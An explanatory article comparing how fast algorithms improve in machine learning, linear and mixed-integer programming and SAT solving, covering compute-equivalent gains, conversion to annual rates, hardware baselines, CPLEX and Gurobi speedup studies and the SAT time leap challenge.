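# How fast machine learning algorithms improve, compared with linear programming, SAT solving, chess and factoring

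## What an algorithmic efficiency gain is and how its rate is stated

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed result. Researchers have measured it in older fields of computing, including linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints), SAT solving (deciding whether a logical formula can be true), chess and factoring large integers. More recently they have measured it in machine learning, where programs learn from examples. It is an open question whether machine learning algorithms improve unusually fast or about as fast as algorithms in these other fields.

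Forecasts of artificial intelligence depend heavily on how fast algorithms become more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own development with no extra hardware or staff. The rate of efficiency progress contributes more uncertainty to the model's result than all its other inputs together, and published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten. They differ partly because the rate is poorly known and partly because people use the same name for different measurements.

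### Computation, training and loss

An algorithm is the procedure a computer follows to turn data into a solution. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, separates two factors that determine how fast a computer finishes a job. Hardware determines how many operations the machine does per second, and the algorithm determines how many the job needs.

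Machine learning researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP is an amount of computation. The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a speed, but authors do not always distinguish the two.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its predictions fit example data. Loss measures how wrong those predictions are, so lower is better. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculate the computation needed to train an image classifier to a target accuracy. They multiply the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes through the set. A better algorithm may reduce the operations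 per image or the number of passes.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and its training computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a common form:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the quantity of training data. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because the data are partly unpredictable. Researchers fit A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer who divides each computation budget well between model size and data gets a single curve of loss against computation. Researchers can use this curve to estimate how much computation an old method would need to reach a result that nobody has reached with it.

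### The compute-equivalent gain

Raw performance scores measure progress poorly. Hernandez and Brown point out that a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than one from 89% to 94%, although both are five points. The first cuts errors about 500-fold, while the second does not quite halve them. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) gives a similar example from chess, where each doubling of a program's speed doubles the positions it examines but adds a roughly constant number of rating points. The same history therefore shows accelerating growth in positions examined but steady growth in rating.

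Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain as a common currency. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train a model with computation C by the old method, as efficiently as that method allows, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the same computation C by the new method, and record the better performance.
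3. Estimate C′, the computation that the old method would need to match that better performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the new method uses 10^21 FLOP and the old one would need 5 × 10^21 to perform as well, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues devised this measure for improvements that developers add after the main training, such as access to a calculator, and other researchers apply it to training methods. They chose training computation as the unit because scaling laws link it closely to general capability. They warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not match the overall benefit of five times the computation, since extra computation tends to help on many tasks and an enhancement may help on only a few.

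A researcher can also hold the old result fixed and ask how little computation the new method needs to match it. Gundlach and colleagues cover both cases with a function f, defined so that the new method with computation C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with computation C. If f is the same at every C, the gain is the same at every performance level. Otherwise the gain is scale-dependent, and a single figure holds only for the scale at which it was measured.

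Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, represents the gain from a better method as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training computation, with computation on a logarithmic axis. The size of the shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute is actual training computation multiplied by this gain, so a developer who uses four times the computation with a method three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute.

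Effective compute is a convenient simplification, and *GATE*, a model of the economics of AI automation (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), lists some of what it leaves out. For example, developers may reduce the computation needed for an existing capability faster than they extend what the best systems can do, but effective compute treats both as the same kind of advance, which matters a good deal when comparing rates. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to match a capability that an earlier model has already reached. Hernandez and Brown measure this, and they argue that it misses whatever algorithmic advance first made the capability possible.

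The word "algorithmic" is also used more loosely in machine learning than elsewhere. Most efficiency studies in machine learning count better training data as part of the gain, and for that reason Epoch AI calls "algorithmic progress" probably a misnomer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead lists data as a driver of progress separate from algorithms and computation. A linear programming solver has no training data to improve. Machine learning rates therefore include a source of improvement that the older fields lack, which biases comparisons in machine learning's favour.

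In those older fields, the nearest equivalent of a compute-equivalent gain is the machine-independent speedup, which is an old program's running time divided by a new program's on the same computer and the same problems. When nobody can run the programs, researchers can count operations instead. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) divide the number of operations the old algorithm needs on a problem of size n by the number the new one needs on the same problem.

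### More work, or a larger problem

Two other ways of stating progress often appear beside efficiency gains, and neither converts automatically into one.

One way to state an efficiency gain is to report how much more a fixed amount of computation achieves. For a classical algorithm, this gives the same number as reporting how much less computation a fixed task needs. If sorting a list takes a tenth of the operations it used to, the same computer can sort ten lists of that length in the time it took to sort one. In machine learning, the gain usually appears as a better model, and the improvement is measured in benchmark points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore distinguishes a fall in the training computation needed for a given capability from a rise in the capability reached with a given amount of computation. Converting that rise into a compute-equivalent gain requires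 a scaling law for the old method.

Progress can also be stated as how much larger a problem the new algorithm can solve. Suppose an old algorithm takes n³ steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes n². At n = 1,000, the old algorithm takes a billion steps and the new one a million, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. But in a billion steps, the new algorithm can solve a problem of size 31,600, only about 32 times larger. If the advance took ten years, efficiency doubled every year and problem size every two years. The two measures differ even more for algorithms whose number of steps grows exponentially. If a problem takes 2^n steps, a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency raises the largest solvable n by about ten. Sherry and Thompson prefer the efficiency measure, partly because measuring problem size requires assuming how much computing power is available. Integer factoring records are given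 in digits, which measure problem size.

### From a total gain to a yearly rate

Studies cover periods of different lengths, so a comparison needs a rate. If the total gain is F over t years, then

annual improvement factor = F^(1/t)

doubling time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln(annual improvement factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take an invented field whose algorithms became 100 times as efficient in ten years. The annual improvement factor is 100^(1/10), or about 1.58. The logarithm of 1.58 is about 0.46 and 12 ln 2 is about 8.32, so efficiency doubles every 18 months. Going the other way, a doubling every 18 months means 12/18 of a doubling each year, 2^(12/18) is about 1.59, and ten years at that rate give a gain of about 100 (the small difference comes from rounding 18.06 months to 18).

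Gains compound, so a 100-fold gain over ten years is an annual factor of about 1.58, not the 10 found by dividing 100 by ten. Sherry and Thompson subtract 1 from the annual factor and report the result as a percentage, so 1.58 becomes 58% a year. The same progress can be stated as a 37% yearly fall in the computation needed for a fixed result, since 1/1.58 is about 0.63.

| Annual improvement factor | Yearly fall in computation needed | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
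|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 9% | 87 months | 2.6-fold |
| 1.41 | 29% | 24 months | 32-fold |
| 1.58 | 37% | 18 months | 100-fold |
| 2 | 50% | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| 3 | 67% | 7.6 months | 59,000-fold |
| 10 | 90% | 3.6 months | 10 billion-fold |

Over a decade, improving threefold a year produces a total gain nearly 60 times as large as improving twofold a year. Gains from independent sources multiply. If algorithms improve 1.58-fold a year and hardware improves 1.41-fold, the whole system becomes 2.24 times as fast each year, which means its speed doubles about every ten months. Gains from successive years also multiply, so the right way to average them is the geometric mean. A program that became four times as fast in one year and did not change in the next improved twofold a year on average, not 2.5-fold as the arithmetic mean would give.

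### Two hardware baselines

Authors commonly judge an algorithmic rate by setting it against the growth in computer speed, and they use two different baselines for this.

The simpler baseline is Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years. Gordon Moore observed growth in the number of components on a chip, and later writers extended this to computing power in general. Hernandez and Brown apply the two-year doubling over seven years, which gives an 11-fold increase, and Gundlach and colleagues apply it over ten, which gives a 32-fold increase.

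Sherry and Thompson instead use the best measured scores on the SPECint benchmark from 1978 to 2017. SPECint tests how fast a processor handles integer arithmetic in a single thread, meaning one instruction stream at a time, as *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) explains. Measured scores have an advantage over a rule of thumb because chips did not improve at a steady rate. Single-thread performance grew by roughly 50% a year in the 1990s but by only 3 or 4% a year in the late 2010s.

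An algorithm that improves 1.3-fold a year improves more slowly than Moore's law, at 1.41-fold, and even more slowly than the processors of the 1990s did, but much faster than those of the late 2010s. So the claim that algorithms in some field "outpaced hardware" means little unless it specifies the hardware and the years. Neither baseline fits machine learning especially well, since neural networks train on chips that do floating-point arithmetic in parallel, and SPECint doesn't test floating-point arithmetic or parallel processing.

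The hardware baseline is sometimes used to calculate the algorithmic gain. When old and new programs never ran on the same machine, Grace removes the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress, so any error in the hardware figure causes an error in the algorithmic one. If a field's results came 1,000 times as fast after ten years and hardware improved 32-fold, algorithms contributed about 31-fold, or 1.41-fold a year. If hardware actually improved 100-fold, algorithms contributed tenfold, or 1.26-fold a year.

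### The choices behind every measurement

Anyone who publishes a rate of algorithmic progress has settled five things, whether or not the publication mentions them.

- The fixed result: an accuracy, a loss, a proof that a solution is optimal. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, show why this matters so much. If the target is easy, an old model gets there with a little more computation and the new algorithm looks like a small advance. If the target is hard, the algorithm gets nearly all the credit, and an old model that could never reach the target at any budget leaves the gain without a finite value. A cap on running time distorts in the opposite direction. An old program that would have needed a month goes into the record at the cap, which makes it look faster than it was.
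- The test problems. People tend to write about problems on which progress was fast, and Grace advises readers to treat many such estimates as optimistic rather than representative. She trusts competitions more than retrospective surveys, and problems that someone picked out early more than problems picked after the progress had happened. Even a competition can mislead if it reuses published problems, because developers can tune their programs to them.
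- The problem size. Sherry and Thompson give a small example: replacing an algorithm that takes n steps with one that takes log n steps (to base 2) is a twofold gain at n = 4 and a fourfold gain at n = 16. In machine learning the computation spent on training plays a similar part, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides advances by whether their benefit depends on it.
- The period. Algorithms can improve in jumps, and F^(1/t) spreads a jump evenly over whatever years the researcher includes. A single 100-fold discovery works out at 1.58-fold a year over ten years and 2.15-fold a year over six. Sherry and Thompson start the clock no earlier than 1940, since otherwise an algorithm known to the ancient Greeks would show a yearly rate of almost zero.
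- The reference algorithm, meaning the older method against which the gain is measured. Davidson and colleagues require that the old method train as efficiently as it can, because a badly tuned predecessor inflates the gain of whatever replaced it. They also note that the gain is relative to a family of models. With scale dependence, Gundlach and colleagues add, a change of reference algorithm can alter the yearly rate as well as the total.

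## Linear and integer programming: timing old and new solvers on the same machine

Old versions of commercial linear programming solvers survive, so researchers can measure software speedups directly by running old and new versions on the same machine. The speedups range from about 1.1-fold to 2-fold a year, depending on the years compared, the test problems and how researchers count problems that the old version never finished.

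A linear program asks for the plan that maximises or minimises some total, such as profit, when every limit on the plan is a weighted sum of quantities. Suppose a workshop makes desks and bookcases. A desk takes six hours of work and one sheet of plywood and earns $50. A bookcase takes four hours and two sheets and earns $40. The workshop has 24 hours and six sheets. With x desks and y bookcases, the problem is:

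maximise 50x + 40y

subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24 (hours), x + 2y ≤ 6 (plywood), x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0

The best plan is three desks and one and a half bookcases, which earns $210. If the workshop can't sell half a bookcase, x and y must be whole numbers and the problem becomes an integer program. If only some quantities must be whole numbers, it is a mixed-integer program. Rounding down to three desks and one bookcase earns $190, but four desks and no bookcases would earn $200. Because rounding the linear answer can miss the best whole-number plan, solving an integer program requires a search.

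### What a solver does

The limits enclose a region of permitted plans, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in the 1940s, starts at a corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner. In the workshop example, it could start at the plan of making nothing, move to four desks ($200), then move to three desks and one and a half bookcases ($210), where it stops because no neighbouring corner earns more. A variant, the dual simplex algorithm, starts from a plan that breaks some limits but would earn at least as much as any permitted one, and repairs it step by step. Interior-point methods, also known as barrier methods, move through the inside of the region instead of along its edge. Before any of these start, presolve simplifies the model. For example, it would delete a limit of ten desks, since the hours already rule out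 more than four.

Solvers use branch and bound for integer programs. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and gets $210 with 1.5 bookcases. It then splits the problem in two. Requiring at least two bookcases gives $180. Allowing at most one gives $206.67 with 3⅓ desks, so the solver splits that case again. Allowing at most three desks gives $190, and requiring at least four gives $200. After five linear programs, no remaining branch can beat $200, so the solver has proved that four desks is the best plan.

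A cutting plane can shorten this search. Adding an eighth of the hours limit to a quarter of the plywood limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5, and since the number of items must be whole, x + y ≤ 4. This new limit excludes no whole-number plan, but it excludes three desks and one and a half bookcases, so the linear program now gives four desks straight away. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes a supply-chain model on which the 1997 version of the CPLEX solver examined 489,870 subproblems, while the 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and examined 12 subproblems.

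### Running successive versions of CPLEX

In *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, Robert Bixby (2002) tracked linear programming software from 1987. He founded CPLEX and later Gurobi, so he had a commercial interest in the progress he measured. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) summarises his conclusion that algorithms and computers had each become about a thousand times as fast. From 1997 to 2001, the geometric mean speedup was only 2.3 over 677 models, but it exceeded 20 for models with more than 500,000 constraints. That is 1.23-fold a year overall and at least 2.1-fold a year for the largest models.

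The speedup also grew with model size in a family of models for planning military airlifts. CPLEX 8.0 (2002) was four times as fast as CPLEX 1.0 (1988) on a model with 2,953 constraints and 1,695 times as fast on one with 114,944. These are average gains of 1.10-fold and 1.70-fold a year.

Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, extends the linear programming result to 2004. He ran primal simplex, dual simplex and a barrier method on each model in his test set and kept the fastest time. On that measure, CPLEX became 3,300 times as fast in 16 years, or a factor of 1.66 a year. Computers became about 1,600 times as fast, or a factor of 1.59 a year. The algorithmic gain was only about twice the hardware gain over the whole period, though Bixby describes it as far in excess. He reports essentially no improvement in the standard linear programming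 algorithms after 2004.

In late 2007 he ran a larger test on mixed-integer programs. He used 1,892 models (1,852 in his later slides) from a library he had collected from companies and academics over almost twenty years. He recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11 (2007), and ran each on every model on identical machines, with a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. He then compared each version with the next on the models that at least one of the two had solved. He counted unfinished runs as taking the full 30,000 seconds and took the geometric mean of the time ratios. Multiplying these means gave an improvement of over 29,000-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

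Progress was uneven. The largest improvement, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers of CPLEX added about thirty years of published theory, including cutting planes, to the product. An annual rate of improvement for 1991 to 2007 therefore includes gains from much older ideas.

The 29,000 also depends heavily on the chain of comparisons. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of CPLEX 1.2 with CPLEX 11.0, by Andrea Lodi, which found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9 on 1,734 models. That is 1.3-fold a year for the same two programs. An invented case with a 1,000-second limit shows how the two methods can disagree so much:

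| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Model 2 | unfinished | unfinished | 10 s |

The comparison of A with B gives a ratio of 10. It uses only model 1, because neither version finished model 2. The comparison of B with C uses both models and gives ratios of 1 and 100, whose geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the results of the two steps gives 100. Comparing A with C directly gives ratios of 10 and 100, whose geometric mean is about 32. Multiplying the steps would also have given about 32 if each step had included both models.

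Nobody knows how long version A would have needed for model 2, so neither number is the true speedup. The chain in effect assumes that models too hard to solve within the time limit were speeding up as much as the models that could be solved. The direct comparison assumes that version A was about to finish when the limit stopped it. CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% of 1,852 models within 30,000 seconds, so most of the evidence on the total gain depends on one of these assumptions. Bixby calls the 29,000 a "projected" improvement.

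### The 43,000-fold claim

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology published an even larger figure in its report *Designing a Digital Future*, under the heading "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law". The example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and linear programming algorithms of the day, took about one minute in 2003. This was a speedup of about 43 million times, and the report attributes a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms.

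The algorithms for this model sped up by a factor of 43,000 over 15 years, or 2.04 a year, so their speed doubled about once a year. Hardware sped up by a factor of 1,000 over the same period, or 1.58 a year.

The 82-year figure is an extrapolation, probably from a test that Bixby describes in his 2017 slides. He ran three versions of CPLEX on the same 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 to solve a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. CPLEX 1.0, from 1988, started in November 2002 and took 29.8 days. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, took 1.5 hours, and CPLEX 9.0, from 2003, took 59.1 seconds. The last was about 43,500 times as fast as the first, and 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is about 82 years. Grötschel says in his lecture slides that much of his information, and some of the slides, came from Bixby. If this reconstruction is right, the algorithmic factor was measured, but the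 hardware factor of 1,000 is a round estimate.

The test shows that software alone made at least one very large planning model tens of thousands of times faster to solve. Solving speed rose about 2.0-fold a year up to 1997 and 2.1-fold a year after that, so the gain didn't come from a single jump. The test can't establish an average speedup. Grace considers the example "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups", and large models like this one gained most. Bixby's own average for linear programs over almost the same years is 3,300-fold, about a thirteenth of the speedup in this test.

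The council's report adds that algorithms for mixed-integer programming improved about 30,000-fold between 1991 and 2008. This is almost certainly Bixby's chained figure.

### A test of solvers from 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues compared a later pair of generations. The old solvers were versions of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from 2000 to 2003. The new ones were versions of the same three plus Gurobi and COPT, mostly from 2019 and 2020. MOSEK and COPT were used only in the linear programming tests. For each model, the researchers kept the fastest time from each generation, since a user with a hard problem would pick whichever solver suited it. They ran all the timed comparisons on one eight-core desktop processor.

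On models that both old and new solvers solved within 24 hours, the new solvers were about nine times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer programs. Compounded over twenty years, that is a gain of 12% a year for linear programs and 22% for mixed-integer programs. The speedup varied widely between models. Old and new solvers both took about two seconds on one integer program, while the new solvers took a second or less on others that took the old ones up to 6,000 seconds.

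To measure hardware separately, the researchers ran one old program on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the new machine. The new machine was 21 times as fast on average over 33 linear programs, ranging from 16 to 47. In a second test, on network problems, it was about 20 times as fast. The Moore's law baseline, a doubling every two years, would have made it 1,024 times as fast. Algorithms for linear programming improved less than the hardware and algorithms for mixed-integer programming improved more, but both fell far short of that baseline.

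Running all the solvers on the same machine also doesn't fully separate software gains from hardware gains. The new solvers ran once on one core and once on all eight, and the faster time counted. Apart from some barrier methods, the old programs could use only one core. Some of the "algorithmic" gain therefore comes from new solvers using cores that old programs leave idle.

### Models that went from unsolvable to solved

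Given enough memory, the old linear programming solvers eventually finished every test model that the new ones could solve, and the 24-hour limit excluded only four of 60 models. For mixed-integer programs, the 50-fold figure covers only the 105 of 339 models that both generations solved within a day, so it leaves out more than two-thirds of the test set.

Many of the omitted models are now easy. MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection, has 240 benchmark models. On 149 of them, no old solver finished within a day, even on the modern machine. The new solvers finished 123 of those 149 in under ten minutes, and their geometric mean time over all 149 was 104 seconds. The speedup on these models can't be calculated because the old solvers have no finishing times. Dividing a day by 104 seconds gives 830, but that number depends on the one-day limit the researchers chose.

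Koch and colleagues show how much this decision matters by scoring unfinished runs in several ways. The first row below covers models from three editions of MIPLIB, and the other rows cover only MIPLIB 2017.

| Treatment of unfinished runs | Speedup | Annual factor over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model out | 50 | 1.22 |
| Enter a 1-hour limit | 37 | 1.20 |
| Enter a 24-hour limit | 335 | 1.34 |
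| Enter ten times a 24-hour limit | 1,647 | 1.45 |
| Enter 100 times a 24-hour limit | 8,125 | 1.57 |

They recommend reporting both the speedup on models that both generations solved and the share of models that only the new generation could solve. The speedup is a sound measurement on a restricted set, but it probably understates progress on integer programs as a whole because it excludes the models on which solvers improved most. Some biases instead overstate progress. Developers had tuned the newer solvers on MIPLIB models, and people tend to add models to collections like MIPLIB because existing solvers struggle with them.

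A large enough linear program can also go from unsolvable to solved. When researchers published a model called zib03 in January 2008, with 29 million variables, no solver could handle it. In April 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days. Newer solvers on an 88-core machine later took 16.5 hours, a 200-fold speedup from software and hardware together. The first solution has no speedup ratio because there was no earlier solving time to compare it with. For integer programs, Koch and colleagues find that better algorithms almost always account for the change from unsolvable to solved. After that, algorithms and hardware both contribute until the model becomes easy, and any later gains come mostly from hardware.

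### Why the rates differ

The table adds two CPLEX comparisons that Koch and colleagues cite, for 1997 to 2002 and for 2002 to 2012.

| Problems and solvers | Years | Speedup | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning linear program, CPLEX | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 2.04 |
| Linear programs, CPLEX | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.66 |
| Linear programs, best solver | 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.12 |
| Mixed-integer programs, CPLEX, chained | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | 1.90 |
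| Mixed-integer programs, CPLEX, direct | 1991–2007 | 68 | 1.30 |
| Mixed-integer programs, CPLEX, direct | 1997–2002 | 12 | 1.64 |
| Mixed-integer programs, CPLEX, direct | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 1.17 |
| Mixed-integer programs, best solver | 2001–2020 | 50 | 1.22 |

For linear programs, the period probably explains most of the difference. If the earlier rate of 1.66-fold a year had continued from 2001 to 2004, it would account for 4.6-fold of the ninefold gain and leave a factor of two for the next 16 years. That is about 1.04-fold a year, which fits Bixby's remark that progress had nearly stopped. The test sets differ, so this is only a rough check.

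For mixed-integer programs, the measured speedup depends as much on the method of measurement as on the period. The two CPLEX rows for 1991 to 2007 cover the same start and end versions but differ by a factor of more than 400. Among the direct comparisons, the largest gains came around 1998, when the backlog of theory was added to CPLEX. Harder problems also sped up more. In the 1997 to 2002 test, models that had taken the old version more than 27 hours sped up 528-fold on average, compared with 12-fold for the whole set. A researcher who wants one annual rate for this field therefore has to choose between a factor of roughly 1.2 per year, for recent progress on problems that were already solvable, and about 1.7 to 2, for the 1990s or for hard problems.

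### Newer results and graphics processors

According to Bixby's 2017 slides, Gurobi 7.0 is 43 times as fast as Gurobi 1.0, which appeared in 2009. That is about 1.6-fold a year, well above the rate that Koch and colleagues found over a longer period that includes those years. The choice of tests can change such results considerably. Bixby gave the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 as 16.2-fold in 2012, but as 9.3-fold in 2017. He combines the Gurobi gains with the earlier CPLEX chain to get a total speedup of over 1.3 million-fold since 1991, or 1.8-fold a year. This total calls for the same caution as the 29,000-fold CPLEX gain it includes.

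New companies have since entered the field. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (2026) lists solvers from Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo and reports that some rank among the fastest in the standard public benchmarks. These rankings compare only current products, so they don't show how fast solvers have improved.

Graphics processors make it harder to separate gains from algorithms and gains from hardware. In 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading solver for linear or mixed-integer programs used them. These chips work best on dense tables of numbers, but the tables in the models that solvers handle are almost entirely zeros. First-order methods suit the chips better because each step consists mainly of multiplying the table of constraints by a list of numbers, and graphics processors can do many of those multiplications at once. First-order methods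 take many more steps than simplex or barrier methods and often stop at a less exact answer, so a fair test must require the same accuracy from every method.

Suppose a barrier method takes 100 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a first-order method takes 400 seconds on the same processor but 10 on a graphics processor. The user gets a tenfold gain, but by the machine-independent measure the new method is four times slower and the whole gain comes from hardware. The old method might run little faster on the graphics processor, though, in which case the user needs both the new chip and the new algorithm. A benchmark that times only the barrier method on the ordinary processor and the first-order method on the graphics processor measures the combined effect of algorithm and hardware. Researchers would need to time each method on both machines before counting the tenfold gain as algorithmic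 progress.

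## SAT solving: new programs on old computers against old programs on new ones

Better software has made SAT solvers roughly 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast each year on problems that older solvers could already finish. The range is wide partly because many experiments count the problems a solver finishes within a time limit, and that count doesn't convert directly into a speedup.

### From backtracking to clause learning

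A SAT problem has variables that are each true or false, and a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause holds if at least one of its entries is true. Suppose program A needs both program B and program C, but B and C can't be on the same computer. If each letter stands for installing that program, the formula is:

(not A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C)

A computer with only B installed meets all three clauses, so the formula is satisfiable. If the user insists on having A, that adds a fourth clause, and the solver then has to prove that no solution exists.

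Three variables allow eight combinations of values, and each further variable doubles the number, so 300 variables allow about 2 × 10^90. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every SAT problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and every solver in this section takes exponentially long on some formulas. Solvers still handle many large problems from industry, and *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that improved practical solving by orders of magnitude. Worst-case operation counts would not reflect most of this progress, so researchers have to run the programs to measure it.

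In the early 1990s the leading method was DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. A DPLL solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and goes back when a clause fails. In the example, if it guesses that A is true, the first clause forces B, the second forces C, and the third fails, so the solver goes back and makes A false.

Now suppose the formula has 20 other variables, unrelated to A, and the solver guessed those first. Each time it changes one of those guesses, it may try A again and reach the same contradiction, up to about a million times. Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, prevents this by working out which guesses caused the contradiction and adding a clause that rules them out, in this case "not A". The solver can also jump back over guesses that played no part in the contradiction. The solver Grasp introduced clause learning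 in the mid-1990s. In 2001 Chaff made it much faster, partly by tracking only two entries in each clause and partly by choosing the next variable with a rule that takes little computation.

### The time leap challenge

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares new solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had 2.6 GHz Xeon processors from 2019. In the revised version of the experiment, the old solvers were Jerusat, siege_v3 and Forklift, all from 2003. The new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019), which won that year's main SAT contest.

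Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 test problems, called instances. The instances came from a collection that other researchers had sampled from contests held in 2009 and 2012. The table gives the number solved. The last two columns count an instance if any of the three solvers solved it.

| Solvers | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Any of the three, 1999 | Any of the three, 2019 |
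|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat, siege_v3, Forklift | 38, 43, 43 | 71, 96, 105 | 53 | 134 |
| MapleSat19, CaDiCaL, Glucose | 72, 100, 105 | 187, 184, 188 | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old computer solved an average of 92 instances, and old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 91. Fichte and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner, that the new software had a slight advantage, and that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. The new software's advantage depends on the measure. The best solver on each side solved 105 instances, and as a group the old solvers solved 134, compared with 124 for the new ones.

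The result also depends on which solvers are in the teams. Siege_v4, released only a year after siege_v3, solved 116 instances on the new computer, more than any new solver did on the old one. The computers are also 20 years apart but the solvers only 13 to 16, so if software matched hardware, it improved faster per year.

The 2020 version of the experiment had a different old team: Grasp, zChaff and siege_v3. That team solved an average of 80 instances against 94 for the new solvers, a much clearer win for software. But Fichte and colleagues had not checked whether the answers were right. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call this experiment "bogus". They point to an unsolvable instance that zChaff declared satisfiable within 0.1 seconds, and argue that correcting such errors would favour the new software further. The revision dropped Grasp and zChaff for their errors,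 but their replacements were stronger, so the gap nearly closed instead.

The experiment also shows that faster hardware helps some algorithms much more than others. Donald Knuth has written solvers in the styles of several periods. His basic DPLL solver solved six instances on either computer, while his basic CDCL solver solved 30 on the old one and 98 on the new one. If a method's running time doubles with each added variable, a computer 20 times as fast lets it handle only about four more variables. MapleSat19 solved less than half as many instances on the old computer as on the new one, perhaps because its developers had tuned it to modern processors with large caches. Some of the gain from new software therefore appears only on new hardware, and can't be attributed to either alone.

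### Turning a count into a rate

If we make the strong assumption that a new solver is s times as fast as an old one on every instance, the tie implies that software gains about matched hardware gains on this set. Let N(T) be the number of instances that the old solver finishes in T seconds on the old computer. On a computer h times as fast, the old solver finishes N(900h) instances within the 900-second limit. The new solver finishes N(900s) on the old computer. Since the counts are equal, s is about equal to h, but we can't calculate either value from the counts.

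The estimated yearly rate of software improvement depends almost entirely on h, which has to come from another source. The modern desktop in Koch and colleagues' tests was about 20 times as fast as their 870 MHz Pentium III. The Pentium III in the time leap challenge ran at about half that clock speed, so h might be nearer 40. Over the 16 years from 2003 to 2019, a 20-fold software gain is 1.21-fold a year, and a 40-fold gain is 1.26-fold. Assuming that hardware followed Moore's law for 20 years would make h 1,024, and the same tie would then imply a software gain of 1.54-fold a year.

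The assumption of a uniform speedup is also false, because software helps some instances far more than others. In the invented example below, the new computer is 20 times as fast on all three instances, while the new solver is 5, 10 and 80 times as fast.

| | Old solver, old computer | Old solver, new computer | New solver, old computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1 | 4,000 s | 200 s | 800 s |
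| Instance 2 | 10,000 s | 500 s | 1,000 s |
| Instance 3 | 60,000 s | 3,000 s | 750 s |

With a 600-second limit, the new computer wins by two instances to none. With 900 seconds the result is a 2–2 tie, and with 1,200 seconds the new solver wins 3–2. The choice of instances can also change the result. Many problems like instance 3 would make software look far more important than hardware, and many like instance 1 would do the opposite.

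Fichte and colleagues also had to choose which problems to test. They rejected a collection from the early 1990s because Glucose solved almost all of it in under a second per instance, which would have left little room for differences between solvers. They also rejected recent contest problems because many were too large to run on the old computer. Leaving these out probably put the new solvers at a disadvantage, since their developers work on such problems. But researchers had often used the chosen collection to tune solvers, which probably helped the new ones.

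Biere and colleagues report a case where the time limit decides the result. After 2,500 seconds, the 2016 contest winner switches to another rule for choosing variables. It then solves many more of the problems from 2002 in quick succession, which a 900-second test would miss. The effect is weaker on problems from 2011 and almost disappears on later sets.

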